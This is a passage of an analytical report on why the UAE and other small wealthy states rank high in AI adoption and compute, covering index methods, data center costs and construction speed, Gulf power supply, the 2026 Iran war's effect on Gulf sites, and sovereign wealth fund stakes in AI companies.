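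The UAE leads the world on Microsoft's measure, but the Gulf states are behind on Anthropic's. Microsoft counts people who use any of the main AI tools, while Anthropic measures how much people use Claude. Claude is especially popular with programmers, which would favor Israel on Anthropic's measure. A country where most office workers occasionally ask ChatGPT to write an email would score high on Microsoft's measure and low on Anthropic's.

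These regressions provide little information about compute. People in Dubai can use a chatbot that runs on chips in Virginia, and many users of chips in Abu Dhabi may live in other countries.

### How the composite rankings are built

Composite rankings, which combine many measures into one score, add another source of disagreement. Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, now published by The Observer, ranked Singapore 3rd and the UAE 20th in 2024. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool ranked the UAE 5th and Singapore 10th of 36 countries, using data for 2023 (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024).

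The Stanford tool uses 42 indicators. It rescales each one so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 100:

score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value) × 100

The tool then takes a weighted average of the indicators within each of eight categories, such as research, the economy and infrastructure. It combines the eight results in a second weighted average. Four senior members of the team each proposed a set of weights, and the tool uses the median of their choices.

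Dividing by population greatly changes the ranking. The United States had the highest total score, at 70, followed by China with 40 and the UAE with 23. Per head, Luxembourg led with 47, followed by Singapore with 44 and the United States with 27. Fattorini and colleagues also name Finland, Ireland, Israel, Britain, Switzerland and Sweden as strong performers per head, but not the UAE.

Even the ranking by total favors small states in some ways. It includes several indicators that are rates, such as AI's share of job postings, the concentration of AI talent and internet speed. Luxembourg can lead the world on a rate with a few thousand people. In the tool's sub-index for economic competitiveness, which isn't adjusted for population, Luxembourg scored 26.3 and China 27.1. The tool also fills in missing data with the median across countries, so a small state with no figure for a total, such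 as the number of published papers, gets the median score.

The weights can easily move a country several places, because the scores below the top few are close together. The UAE beat France by 0.18 points and South Korea by 2.2. Suppose, for illustration, that the UAE scored 50 on the economy pillar, that this pillar had a fifth of the total weight, and that the UAE averaged 15.9 on everything else:

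0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 15.9 = 22.7

If the pillar had a tenth of the weight, the score would be:

0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 15.9 = 19.3

That would put the UAE behind France and South Korea if their scores stayed the same. The UAE's actual economy score also depended partly on unusual deals. In 2023 it was among the top three countries for two kinds of AI investment, minority stakes and public offerings. Fattorini and colleagues warn that one exceptional year can distort a country's rank, and they plan to add three- or five-year averages.

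### Why the predictions miss

**Chips, capital and people cross borders.** The baseline assumes that a country's own economy produces, uses and pays for its AI. That works tolerably for services people buy where they live, such as haircuts, but badly for merchant ships, since foreign owners register huge fleets in Liberia and Panama. The Abu Dhabi campus is similar to those ship registries because it will run American chips for OpenAI, whose customers are all over the world. The UAE's population therefore puts almost no limit on the demand for its compute. Researchers can move as well, so a country's universities limit its talent less strictly than one might expect.

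**GDP leaves out foreign assets.** GDP counts what a country produces within its borders in a year. Shares that a state's fund holds in New York add to the state's wealth, but the companies' profits don't add to its GDP. At Epoch's estimate of $37.9 billion, the planned gigawatt would cost about 6 percent of the UAE's annual GDP. A state with $1 trillion in foreign assets could pay for it by selling less than 4 percent of them. Beckley's idea of net resources would include these assets, but GDP times GDP per head doesn't.

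AI projects don't scale down with a country's population, so a single project can raise a small country's total by a much larger percentage than a large country's. If the first two buildings of the Abu Dhabi campus fill up as planned, they will add 253,000 H100-equivalents to the UAE's known total of about 10,000, a 26-fold increase. The same chips would have raised the American total at the end of 2025 by 2 percent. Large investments have a similar effect. Stanford HAI counts 28 private AI deals of more than $1 billion in 2025. One more such deal would have more than doubled the UAE's private AI investment for the year and raised the American total by about a third of a percent.

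Because data centers come in large units, small countries tend toward the top or bottom of any per-capita ranking. If projects of equal size arrive at random, a country that expects n of them will typically get about √n more or fewer. That is a deviation of 10 percent for a country that expects 100 projects and 50 percent for one that expects four. Most small countries will have no giant campus and will fall below the level that GDP or population predicts, while a few will be far above it. One new university can likewise sharply change a small country's count of researchers.

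A government may have the money, land and electricity for a million chips and still receive none if the US government refuses the export license. It can install only as many chips as it can pay for and the supplier's government permits. The regression leaves out the export limit, so a single American decision can move a country from far below the baseline to far above it without any change in its GDP or population.

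**Analysts choose the outliers after seeing the results.** Any regression on many countries produces some large residuals. If the residuals of 147 economies were pure chance and followed a normal distribution, about three economies would be more than two standard deviations above the line, and the probability of at least one would be 97 percent. A writer could then convincingly credit each one's position to visionary leadership, even though the cause was chance. The choice of measure makes the problem worse, since the UAE can be 1st, 5th, 20th or below average depending on which one the writer picks. These accounts also tend to leave out small rich countries that never became outliers.

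We can test an outlier by seeing whether it persists in new data. The UAE and Singapore have ranked first and second in all four rounds of Microsoft's data. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, though a lasting bias in the method could. The lead in Claude use per person has been less stable. Israel led in the 2025 report. *Anthropic Data Shows Australia Punches Above Weight in AI Adoption* (Pinkston, 2026) put Australia seventh in March 2026, with a score of 4.1. By July it was first, with a score above 6 (Tarre, 2026, *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*). Some of that increase may come from a change of method, because Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) introduced a new way of sampling conversations.

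**Sampling noise explains very little.** A count of chips isn't a sample, so it has no sampling error, although it can be incomplete or wrong. Adoption estimates come from samples, but large ones, and Misra and colleagues publish no separate estimates for countries with fewer than 2 million people, where sampling error would be worst. Even a random sample of only 1,000 people in the UAE would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, far smaller than the UAE's 21.5-point lead over third-placed Norway in the first quarter of 2026.

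## Why are very large data centers built in small countries?

Data centers can serve customers in other countries because distance adds very little delay to most AI work. A 1,000-token answer is only a few kilobytes of text, and light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second. London is roughly 5,500 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, so a question and its answer need at least this long in transit:

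2 × 5,500 ÷ 200,000 = 0.055 seconds

New York is about twice as far, so the minimum delay is 0.11 seconds. Cable detours and network equipment add to this, but a chatbot often takes several seconds to write its answer, so few users would notice the extra delay. Distance matters even less for training, because no customer is waiting for an answer.

Some AI work can't be sent to distant data centers. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the examples of self-driving cars, industrial robots and live translation. If the work is too heavy for a chip in the car or robot, it needs a data center nearby. Privacy and data sovereignty laws also require some work to stay inside a country, however fast the connection abroad is.

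The Gulf is well placed to serve nearby regions. Alexander notes that cables carrying about a fifth of global data run through it, and that its data centers can reach Africa, Central Asia and Eastern Europe faster than American ones can. But distance doesn't explain why a company would choose Abu Dhabi, since it could also put most of its chips in Texas or Finland without being too far from its users.

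### What a year of delay costs

Phillips-Robins and his coauthors built a financial model that estimates what the same data center would be worth in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, Britain and the United States. The hypothetical site draws 100 megawatts, half as much as the two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi. A large cloud company builds it on empty land, pays in cash and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips. It rents them out at $10 an hour, and they are in use 70 percent of the time. One chip then earns:

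$10 × 730 hours × 0.7 ≈ $5,100 a month

The full site earns nearly $200 million a month at first, which implies just under 40,000 chips. The model subtracts the costs of construction, equipment, electricity, staff and taxes over twelve years. It then adds an estimate of what the business would be worth at the end, eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. Money that arrives later counts for less, at a rate of about 6 percent a year after inflation:

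value today = cash flow in year t ÷ 1.06ᵗ

An American site comes out at about $10 billion. The table shows how much value it would lose from various changes.

| Change | Loss of value (million US$) |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| Three-month delay | 178 |
| 20% tariff on servers, buyers bear 60% of it | 172 |
| Hot climate, compared with Finland's | 60 |

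We can roughly reproduce the first row. A one-year delay raises t by 1 for every cash flow, which divides the total by 1.06. This reduces the $10 billion to $9.43 billion, and the loss of $566 million is close to the model's $543 million. Most of the result therefore follows from the 6 percent discount rate, and a company that borrows at higher rates would lose a larger share. The figure also covers only rental income. An AI developer that gets its chips a year earlier can train better models sooner and win customers with them, so delay probably costs a company like OpenAI more than the model's estimate.

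Time to power is the time from a project's approval to its first operation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate it at about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Each estimate averages the time needed if the owner waits for a grid connection and the time needed if gas turbines on the site supply the power until the connection is ready.

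The UAE ranks first of the ten countries, with a value 3.5 percent higher than the United States, and Germany ranks last. An 18-month delay, the gap between the United States and Germany, would reduce the value of an American site by $877 million, or almost a tenth.

Speed explains the UAE's lead over Germany much better than its lead over the United States. Two months are worth only about 1 percent of the site's value, so the other 2.5 percentage points must have other causes, probably including lower taxes. The UAE's standard corporate tax rate is 9 percent, or 15 percent for large multinationals, while the American federal rate is 21 percent.

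### Why cheap land, labor and power matter so little

Chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80 percent of the upfront cost of an AI data center, and they cost about the same everywhere. A country where everything else is half price would therefore save the builder only 10 to 15 percent. Land is about 1 percent of the upfront cost. Phillips-Robins and his coauthors calculate that even a generous 250 acres, at the average American price for data center land, would cost $61 million. By their figures for delay, free land is worth about as much as opening one month sooner. India ranks below the United States despite much lower construction and labor costs, because its projects take longer.

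Electricity matters more than land, but less than one might expect. The model assumes an American price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour:

100,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.075 ≈ $66 million a year

A full site earns that much in about ten days. Aluminum smelters also locate in the Gulf, but because electricity there is cheap. Electricity is often around a third of a smelter's costs, so its price can determine where companies build. By contrast, a Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that available power attracts demand from AI data centers "whatever the power costs".

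Data centers may not be cheaper in the UAE than in the United States. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, compares a 100-megawatt site in both countries and finds that total costs are about the same and energy is cheaper in the United States. The estimate leaves out how long large sites wait for a grid connection, which is where the Carnegie model finds the greatest differences between countries. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, nevertheless considers energy the Gulf's structural advantage over places such as the European Union. GovAI and the Institute can both be right if the advantage is how much power a builder can get within two years. The Gulf also has a price advantage over Europe, since British industrial electricity costs about three times as much as American.

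Large American AI companies build data centers in the UAE partly because they want more sites than they can get at home, where grid connections are slow and local opposition is growing. Lawmakers in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, for example, have proposed blocking new data centers. A site in Abu Dhabi can therefore be worth adding even if a similar site in Texas would be just as good. GovAI lists hedging against American delays among the possible motives, along with subsidies and business opportunities that come with Gulf investment.

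### How much weight the ranking can bear

The UAE ranks first but is nearly tied with the United States. The Carnegie team based the American estimate on 20 sites that Epoch AI tracks. Sites with their own power took an average of 13 months, and sites on the grid took 25. The team raised these figures to 18 and 30 months, partly because connection queues have grown and partly out of caution. Without that adjustment, the American average would be 19 months, faster than the UAE's 22.

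The 22-month figure is based largely on a forecast of when one project, Stargate UAE, would open. The project was announced in May 2025, so the forecast implied an opening in March 2027. It has held up fairly well so far, as Khazna began commissioning the first two buildings in December 2026. But a flagship that the country's leaders personally support is likely to be faster than an ordinary project, and Khazna's delayed center in Ajman may be more typical. The best American sites are also faster than Abu Dhabi's. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had its first phase running within 13 to 16 months, and a site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana had nearly 500 megawatts online within 18.

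Revenue is the largest uncertainty. The model assumes that a chip earns the same in every country, but 5 percent more revenue would raise a site's value by about 8.5 percent, more than twice the UAE's lead. When the team checked actual cloud prices for an older generation of chips, most of the countries were within a 10 percent band, and South Korea was 23 percent higher. Differences of that size could easily reorder the top of the ranking. The model also counts cash flows by whole years, so a six-month delay costs $353 million, nearly two-thirds as much as a full-year delay. The team trusts the trends more than any single figure.

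The model doesn't cover Qatar, Singapore, Israel or Saudi Arabia, but it includes another small state, Finland, which has about 5.6 million people and ranks in the top four. Finnish authorities process permits in parallel, and the grid has spare wind power. Yet all the major AI data centers that Phillips-Robins and colleagues could find in Europe, including Finland's, appear to have less combined computing power than the single Indiana site. Speed makes a small country a good location but doesn't guarantee that anyone will build there. The model assumes that the owner already has the money and the chips, and in the UAE both depend on governments.

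### How Abu Dhabi builds quickly

In most countries, connecting a data center to the grid takes longer than building it. A developer applies to a utility, which studies whether the extra load could destabilize the network and puts the project in a queue. New transmission lines may then need agreement from regulators, landowners and local governments. Waits can reach seven years in Germany and northern Virginia, and ten in the Netherlands. Transformers are another bottleneck, and large ones take more than two years on average to be delivered in North America.

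Emirati officials can shorten this process because the state owns the utilities and can order them to serve AI projects first. They can also plan the power plant, transmission line and data center together. Gulf governments subsidize household electricity, so a new data center doesn't raise people's bills as it might in the United States. Alexander points out that political protest is rare, which removes another source of delay. MEED's *Gulf seizes AI opportunities* quotes Karen Young, a Columbia University researcher, who thinks projects like the country's nuclear plant are easier to permit and build in the UAE because a few people control both the funding and the decisions.

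The same concentration of power can produce bad investments or sudden reversals. Alexander accepts this as a general weakness of Gulf governments but thinks concentrated power helped them move early on AI. Kuwait had similar resources and a similar system, but its leaders paid less attention to AI, and it had no national AI strategy until 2024. Building quickly may also make the grid less reliable if planners connect large loads before they reinforce the network.

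The UAE has several sources of power for its data centers. Most Gulf electricity comes from domestic gas, which governments have traditionally sold to power producers at well below market prices. The Barakah nuclear plant has a capacity of 5.6 gigawatts and cost about $5 million per megawatt, less than a third as much as the newest American reactor. In October 2025 Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state-owned renewable energy company, began building a 5.2-gigawatt solar plant with batteries that can store 19 gigawatt-hours. Most of the solar plant's power, originally intended for making hydrogen and ammonia for export, will now go to data centers.

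Solar panels in a sunny desert produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average, so Masdar's plant should supply roughly 1.3 gigawatts, minus some battery losses. The batteries could run a 1-gigawatt data center for 19 hours. Masdar plans to finish the plant in 2027. Once finished, it could supply all of Stargate UAE, but only about a fifth of the full 5-gigawatt campus.

### Can the UAE power 5 gigawatts?

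Zanon puts the full campus at a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand, which implies that the country uses about 20 gigawatts on average. The first 200 megawatts would add 1 percent to that, and all of Stargate UAE would add 5 percent. An ordinary growing grid can absorb these amounts, especially with a new solar plant.

The other 4 gigawatts would be much harder to supply. *Abu Dhabi's power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the emirate's installed capacity is projected to reach 50 gigawatts. Doubling steadily by 2050 would mean demand growth of about 3 percent a year. If the full campus opened by 2030, the date on Epoch's old list, it alone would raise national demand by nearly 6 percent a year. The percentage increase would be larger for Abu Dhabi's own grid, because the emirate uses only part of the country's electricity. The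 campus would need nearly as much power as Barakah produces, and that power already has other users.

The campus's full five gigawatts would be easier to supply later, since they would be a tenth of the capacity Abu Dhabi expects to have in 2050. Electricity is therefore a good explanation for the first gigawatt, but it is also a reason to doubt that the whole campus will run by 2030.

The Gulf as a whole also has limited electricity. The campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, or 6 percent of what the six Gulf monarchies generated in 2023. The region could manage that for one campus, but Saudi Arabia's Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts as well. Phillips-Robins and his coauthors expect AI data centers worldwide to use hundreds of terawatt-hours a year by 2030, and they doubt that the Gulf could supply most of that.

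### Singapore rationed its data centers

Singapore has money, skilled engineers and a capable government, but it has little land and generates nearly all its electricity from imported gas. A campus as large as the 26-square-kilometer one planned in Abu Dhabi would take up 3.5 percent of the country. At full load it would use about three-quarters as much electricity as Singapore does today.

Singapore's government stopped approving new data centers in 2019, according to Mallesons' *Singapore launches 200MW data centre call for application DC-CFA2*. It reopened the market with a pilot round in 2022 and has since allocated capacity in small quotas. It awarded 80 megawatts through the pilot in 2023, according to Caillavet's (2025) *Singapore Launches Application Process for 200MW of New Data Centres*.

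Singapore's second call for data center applications followed in December 2025. Applicants had to get at least half their power from approved green sources and use little of it for cooling, according to Withers' *Singapore's second data centre call for application*. A site may draw at most 125 watts for every 100 that reach the computing equipment. The average Gulf data center draws about 180, though new AI sites with liquid cooling should draw much less.

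Four companies won a provisional total of 200 megawatts of data center capacity in Singapore in August 2026, according to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026). The government received 20 proposals and will wait 18 to 24 months before it reviews the need for another round, according to W.Media's *Singapore’s DC-CFA2 winners announced; third CFA possible* (2026).

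The two rounds total 280 megawatts, a fifth of the 1.4 gigawatts Singapore already had in 2024. Abu Dhabi finished 200 megawatts in 18 months. Singapore's government can presumably decide as quickly as Abu Dhabi's, but it used its control to ration data centers. A strong central government speeds up construction only if it wants the data centers and has room for them.

Much of the demand moved to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, where land and power were easier to get. The distance adds less than a thousandth of a second of delay, so a site there can serve customers in Singapore about as well as a local one. DayOne, a Singapore-based developer, built in Johor before it started its first site at home. The Singapore site has a capacity of just 20 megawatts, according to News Hub Asia's *Singapore’s DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore*.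 Chips in Johor count as Malaysian in any tally by location, even if their owners and users are in Singapore, so Singapore's companies may have a larger position in AI compute than the chips on its territory suggest.

### The war of 2026

The Gulf states had long advertised themselves as safe places for business. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which struck back at all six Gulf monarchies within hours. According to Alexander, the March strikes on Amazon's sites in the UAE and Bahrain were the first wartime attacks on a large commercial cloud provider's data centers. Iran justified the strikes by claiming that the American military ran AI systems on Amazon's machines.

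Amazon groups its data centers into "availability zones", which are far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one shouldn't affect the others. The strikes impaired two of the three zones in the UAE at once. Banks and payment services went down, and Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East. Its services in the region were still disrupted in September.

In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that showed a map of the site, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people later confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war.

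Insurance also became more expensive. By one estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, the price of $100 million of war coverage in the Gulf rose 19-fold to $5 million, and insurers offered less coverage. The chief executive of Constellation Energy asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. He has a commercial interest in the answer because his company sells power to American data centers, but other investors presumably asked the same question.

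The main results of the Carnegie model leave out the war, so its authors ran two additional scenarios:

| | No war | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra delay | none | 6 months | 1 year |
| Extra cost of everything except computing equipment | none | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance per year, as a share of upfront investment | none | 0.5% | 1% |
| UAE site's value compared with an American one | +3.5% | −1.7% | −7.8% |

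The short war would make the UAE slightly worse than the United States but still competitive. The long war would drop it to sixth of the ten.

The insurance assumptions look low compared with the quoted price of 5 percent of the amount insured. At Epoch's estimate for Stargate UAE, a 100-megawatt site costs about $3.8 billion. Insuring it would cost $38 million a year at 1 percent but $190 million at 5 percent, almost three times the electricity bill in the American example. Few owners would insure the full value at that price, and the price may have fallen since the war broke out. But if it stayed at 5 percent for years, even the long-war scenario would be too optimistic.

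The UAE has responded by reconsidering the design of its campus. Four of the six people Reuters interviewed for its September 2026 report in The Straits Times expected the government to spread the sites across the country. Officials were also considering air defenses, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings. The most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review". This is consistent with the report, which said the first phase would continue on its original site with some extra protection. Reuters couldn't determine how close the new plan was to completion, or how it would affect costs and timelines.

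Hardening is probably affordable. If it raised the cost of everything except computing equipment by 20 percent, the total upfront cost would rise by 4 to 6 percent, or around $150 million to $230 million for a 100-megawatt site. That is well below the modeled $543 million cost of a year's delay. Dispersal could be a bigger problem, because every new location needs its own power lines and cooling and possibly a new design. State-owned utilities make dispersal easier in the UAE than in Germany, but the UAE would still lose some of the benefit of building the same design repeatedly in one place.

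Alexander, writing for Rice University's Baker Institute in the spring, argued that the Gulf's advantages would survive the war. He wrote that its leaders were as committed to AI as before and that its sovereign wealth funds were far larger than any likely loss of revenue. No Gulf state had announced the cancellation of a domestic AI project. He also expected that data centers everywhere might need protection from drones, which would reduce the Gulf's relative disadvantage. But his argument depends on how the war ends. If the United States or Israel bombs Iran again every few years, he expects the risk of retaliation could hurt confidence in the Gulf for a long time.

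The two finished buildings partly support Alexander's view. Builders completed them in a year when Iran threatened the site, only a few months later than Mubadala's chief had promised. But construction was well underway before the war, so stopping would have wasted much of the money already spent, whereas a company choosing a site today can still go elsewhere. Stargate UAE's next eight buildings will therefore be a better test, especially if American companies agree to fill them with chips while the threat from Iran remains.

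## What do sovereign wealth funds buy in AI?

By Epoch's estimate, the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE will cost $37.9 billion. Most governments would have to tax or borrow to find that much, but Abu Dhabi's has been saving oil revenue since the 1970s. Its state oil company sells oil abroad for dollars, and much of the profit goes to the government, which spends part of it on salaries, roads and imports. The rest goes into a sovereign wealth fund, which buys shares, bonds and property in other countries and reinvests most of what they earn:

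fund next year = fund this year × (1 + return) + new savings

A government that saves $20 billion a year at a 5 percent return has $1.3 trillion after 30 years, though it paid in only $600 billion. GDP doesn't include these accumulated savings, so two countries with the same GDP can differ enormously in how much their governments could buy immediately.

Alexander puts the assets of the Gulf's sovereign funds at more than $5 trillion and estimates that the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) alone has about $1.2 trillion. The other asset figures in the table are rounded public estimates for 2025. The governments, companies and residents of the six Gulf monarchies invested $313 billion abroad in 2024, or 13 percent of GDP.

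| State | Main funds | Assets (billion US$) | Assets ÷ GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | ADIA, Mubadala (both Abu Dhabi) | 1,500 | 2.3 |
| Qatar | Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | 550 | 2.7 |
| Singapore | GIC, Temasek | 1,100 | 1.7 |
| Saudi Arabia | Public Investment Fund (PIF) | 900 | 0.7 |
| Norway | Government Pension Fund Global | 2,000 | about 4 |

The one-gigawatt Stargate UAE data center would cost 5.7 percent of the UAE's annual GDP but only 3.2 percent of the assets of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA). At a 5 percent return, ADIA would earn that much in about eight months. ADIA isn't known to be paying for the project, so the comparison only shows what Abu Dhabi can afford. The same data center would cost 0.7 percent of Germany's GDP, but most German income belongs to households and companies, and the government has no pot of savings that a few officials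 could spend on one.

Alexander puts the price of a gigawatt lower, at $10 billion to $20 billion or more. The low end would pay for little more than the buildings and their power systems, without the chips.

### Data centers at home

Mubadala and G42 founded MGX, Abu Dhabi's specialist AI investor, in 2024, and it aims for a portfolio of $100 billion. MGX and G42 own Khazna, which is building the campus. They are mainly paying for the location, which puts chips on Emirati soil, brings in a tenant that pays rent and gives the country's energy a new use.

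Sovereign wealth funds get fewer jobs from AI projects than the price suggests. If computing equipment takes its usual share of the budget, $27 billion to $30 billion of Stargate UAE's spending would go to foreign makers of chips and servers. Most of the local jobs are in construction and end when the buildings are finished. Few of those jobs would go to citizens, since migrants make up more than 90 percent of the UAE's population.

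Qatar's fund copied the model in December 2025, when it launched Qai and the $20 billion venture with Brookfield. Saudi Arabia had created Humain as a PIF subsidiary in May 2025. But the PIF is small relative to the Saudi economy, and Humain relies more on outside funding. In January 2026, according to Alexander, Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund provided $1.2 billion for Humain's first 250 megawatts. At Epoch's price for Abu Dhabi, that would cover about an eighth of the cost. Companies such as Amazon, which has agreed to a $5 billion partnership, are supposed to provide some of the rest.

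### Data centers abroad

MGX and Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund joined other investors in October 2025 to buy Aligned Data Centers, a large American operator, in a deal worth $40 billion. Kuwait's money came through an infrastructure partnership that MGX and BlackRock run with Microsoft and Nvidia. Temasek has also invested in that partnership.

Aligned has 5 gigawatts of capacity, some of it still planned, so the buyers paid about $8 billion per gigawatt. This is roughly a fifth of the price in Abu Dhabi because Aligned provides buildings, power and cooling, while its tenants bring their own chips. A fund that owns part of such a company receives rent for years but has no say over what the tenants compute.

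Abu Dhabi's state investors also back data centers in other countries. MGX and Bpifrance, a French state bank, plan a 1.4-gigawatt campus in France for around $10 billion. ADIA joined a $1.6 billion financing round for Vantage Data Centers' expansion in Asia, and in February 2026 Mubadala was reportedly joining a $10 billion buyout of STT, a Singaporean operator. The returns can be very high. Mubadala and the American firm KKR bought CoolIT, which makes liquid cooling for data centers, in 2023 and sold it three years later for $4.75 billion, reportedly 15 times what they had put in. Few investments do nearly as well, and investors publicize their successes more than their failures.

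Investing in the United States also earns goodwill in Washington, which made such investment part of its chip deal with the UAE. MGX is a founding investor in the American Stargate project and has pledged tens of billions of dollars for data centers in the United States. ADQ, another Abu Dhabi fund (now part of a new fund, L'imad), planned to invest up to $12.5 billion in power for American data centers.

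### Shares in AI companies

Gulf funds rarely publish the size of individual investments. Alexander infers from the funding rounds they have joined that they usually invest between a few hundred million and a few billion dollars at a time, and that their combined holdings in the major AI companies are worth tens of billions. The table lists some of the main purchases.

| Investor | Company | Date | Company's value then (billion US$) | Later value (billion US$) |
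|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mubadala | Anthropic | March 2024 | about 18 | 1,500 (November 2026) |
| MGX | OpenAI | October 2024 | 157 | 1,250 (November 2026) |
| Qatari, Omani and Abu Dhabi investors | xAI | November 2024 | 50 | 250 (February 2026) |
| Saudi Arabia | xAI | January 2026 | 250 | 250 (February 2026) |
| GIC | Anthropic | February 2026 | 380 | 1,500 (November 2026) |

An investor's stake gains less value than the company does, because companies keep issuing new shares, which reduces the percentage each existing shareholder owns. Mubadala bought its Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX for $500 million. Alexander gives the stake as 5.3 percent, but at a valuation of $18 billion the money would have bought just under 3 percent. If Mubadala kept all its shares and later issues halved the lower figure, the stake was worth about $20 billion when Anthropic went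 public, 40 times the purchase price.

QIA and MGX also own shares in Anthropic. MGX has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (2026). SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so MGX's xAI stake is presumably now a stake in SpaceX. GIC is among Anthropic's largest investors, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026).

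These stakes come with little control. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic divided its votes when it went public. A trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, but the founders hold 50.1 percent of that vote through a special share. A fund that bought every ordinary share would have the remaining 49.9 percent and couldn't elect a director by itself. Even Amazon and Google, which own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company, hold shares without a vote on general matters.

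Shares may still help a state get access to a company, though this is harder to document than a return. In October 2026, OpenAI was negotiating with UAE investors and also seeking more computing capacity in the UAE. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) attributes this to CNBC, whose source was one unnamed person. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services around the same time. None of this proves that the other deals depended on the investment. But Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser who controls G42, also chairs MGX, so he can negotiate over money and data centers together.

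Abu Dhabi's investments in OpenAI and the campus are riskier in combination because both depend on OpenAI's finances. If OpenAI got into financial trouble, MGX's shares in it would lose value, and OpenAI, the campus's main user, would be less able to pay its rent.

### Why AI companies want this money

AI developers have to pay for chips and buildings years before customers pay to use them. Zinner reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of $1.4 trillion in data center commitments.

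The Middle East Institute argues that the United States needs Gulf capital to build enough compute. That capital matters more to developers like OpenAI and Anthropic, whose spending plans are much larger than their revenue, than to the largest technology companies. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet planned to invest $650 billion in 2026, twice the Gulf's entire capital outflow in 2024, and can pay much of it from their own profits.

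Sovereign funds can also hold shares for longer than venture capital funds, which typically have to return their investors' money after about ten years. ADIA or GIC can keep shares for decades. GIC plans to keep its stake now that Anthropic is public, according to EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026), although it announced this the day after the shares had risen 17 percent. Sovereign funds can also act fast, because a few people can approve a purchase. AI companies at a meeting in Qatar in February 2026 reportedly praised Gulf investors for their expertise, patience and quick decisions, but QIA had organized the meeting, so the companies had little reason to criticize them.

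Anthropic was late to seek this money. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had objected on ethical grounds to working on AI with undemocratic countries. In 2025 he told staff in a memo that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without it "it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier". Wired, which obtained the memo, reported that he also saw a danger that the hope of further investment could give the funds some soft power over the company. Voting rules do not protect the company against that kind of influence.

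A company that can sell shares to the public has less reason to worry about any one investor. Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 raised a record $81 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion* (2026). Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion, including money from a private share sale and extra shares. That is roughly as much as Amodei had hoped the whole Middle East might provide.

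### OpenAI's fundraising in late 2026

OpenAI postponed its stock market listing and turned to private investors, including some from the UAE. In September it sought about $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By early October, MGX was discussing a group of UAE funds that might contribute up to $10 billion, Stanciuc reported. Some investors thought the valuation was too high, and OpenAI lowered it to $1.25 trillion. After a sell-off in AI shares, it also cut the amount it sought to at most $20 billion, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首期融资110亿美元到账 估值升至1.25万亿美元* (2026), relaying Bloomberg.

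The first $11 billion of OpenAI's round arrived in early November. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) names MGX among the investors, but MGX's share isn't public. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) puts the total at $15 billion by November 12. Pritchard's *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (2026) reports that by December 2 OpenAI had extended the round and still hadn't closed it.

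If the UAE funds invested the full $10 billion, they would own about 0.8 percent of OpenAI. At Epoch's price, the same money would pay for 264 megawatts of finished AI data center, more capacity than the two buildings in Abu Dhabi. A fund that only wanted compute would build data centers, but one that expects OpenAI's value to keep rising, or wants access to its chief executive, might reasonably prefer the shares.

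### Rich funds without AI, and AI without rich funds

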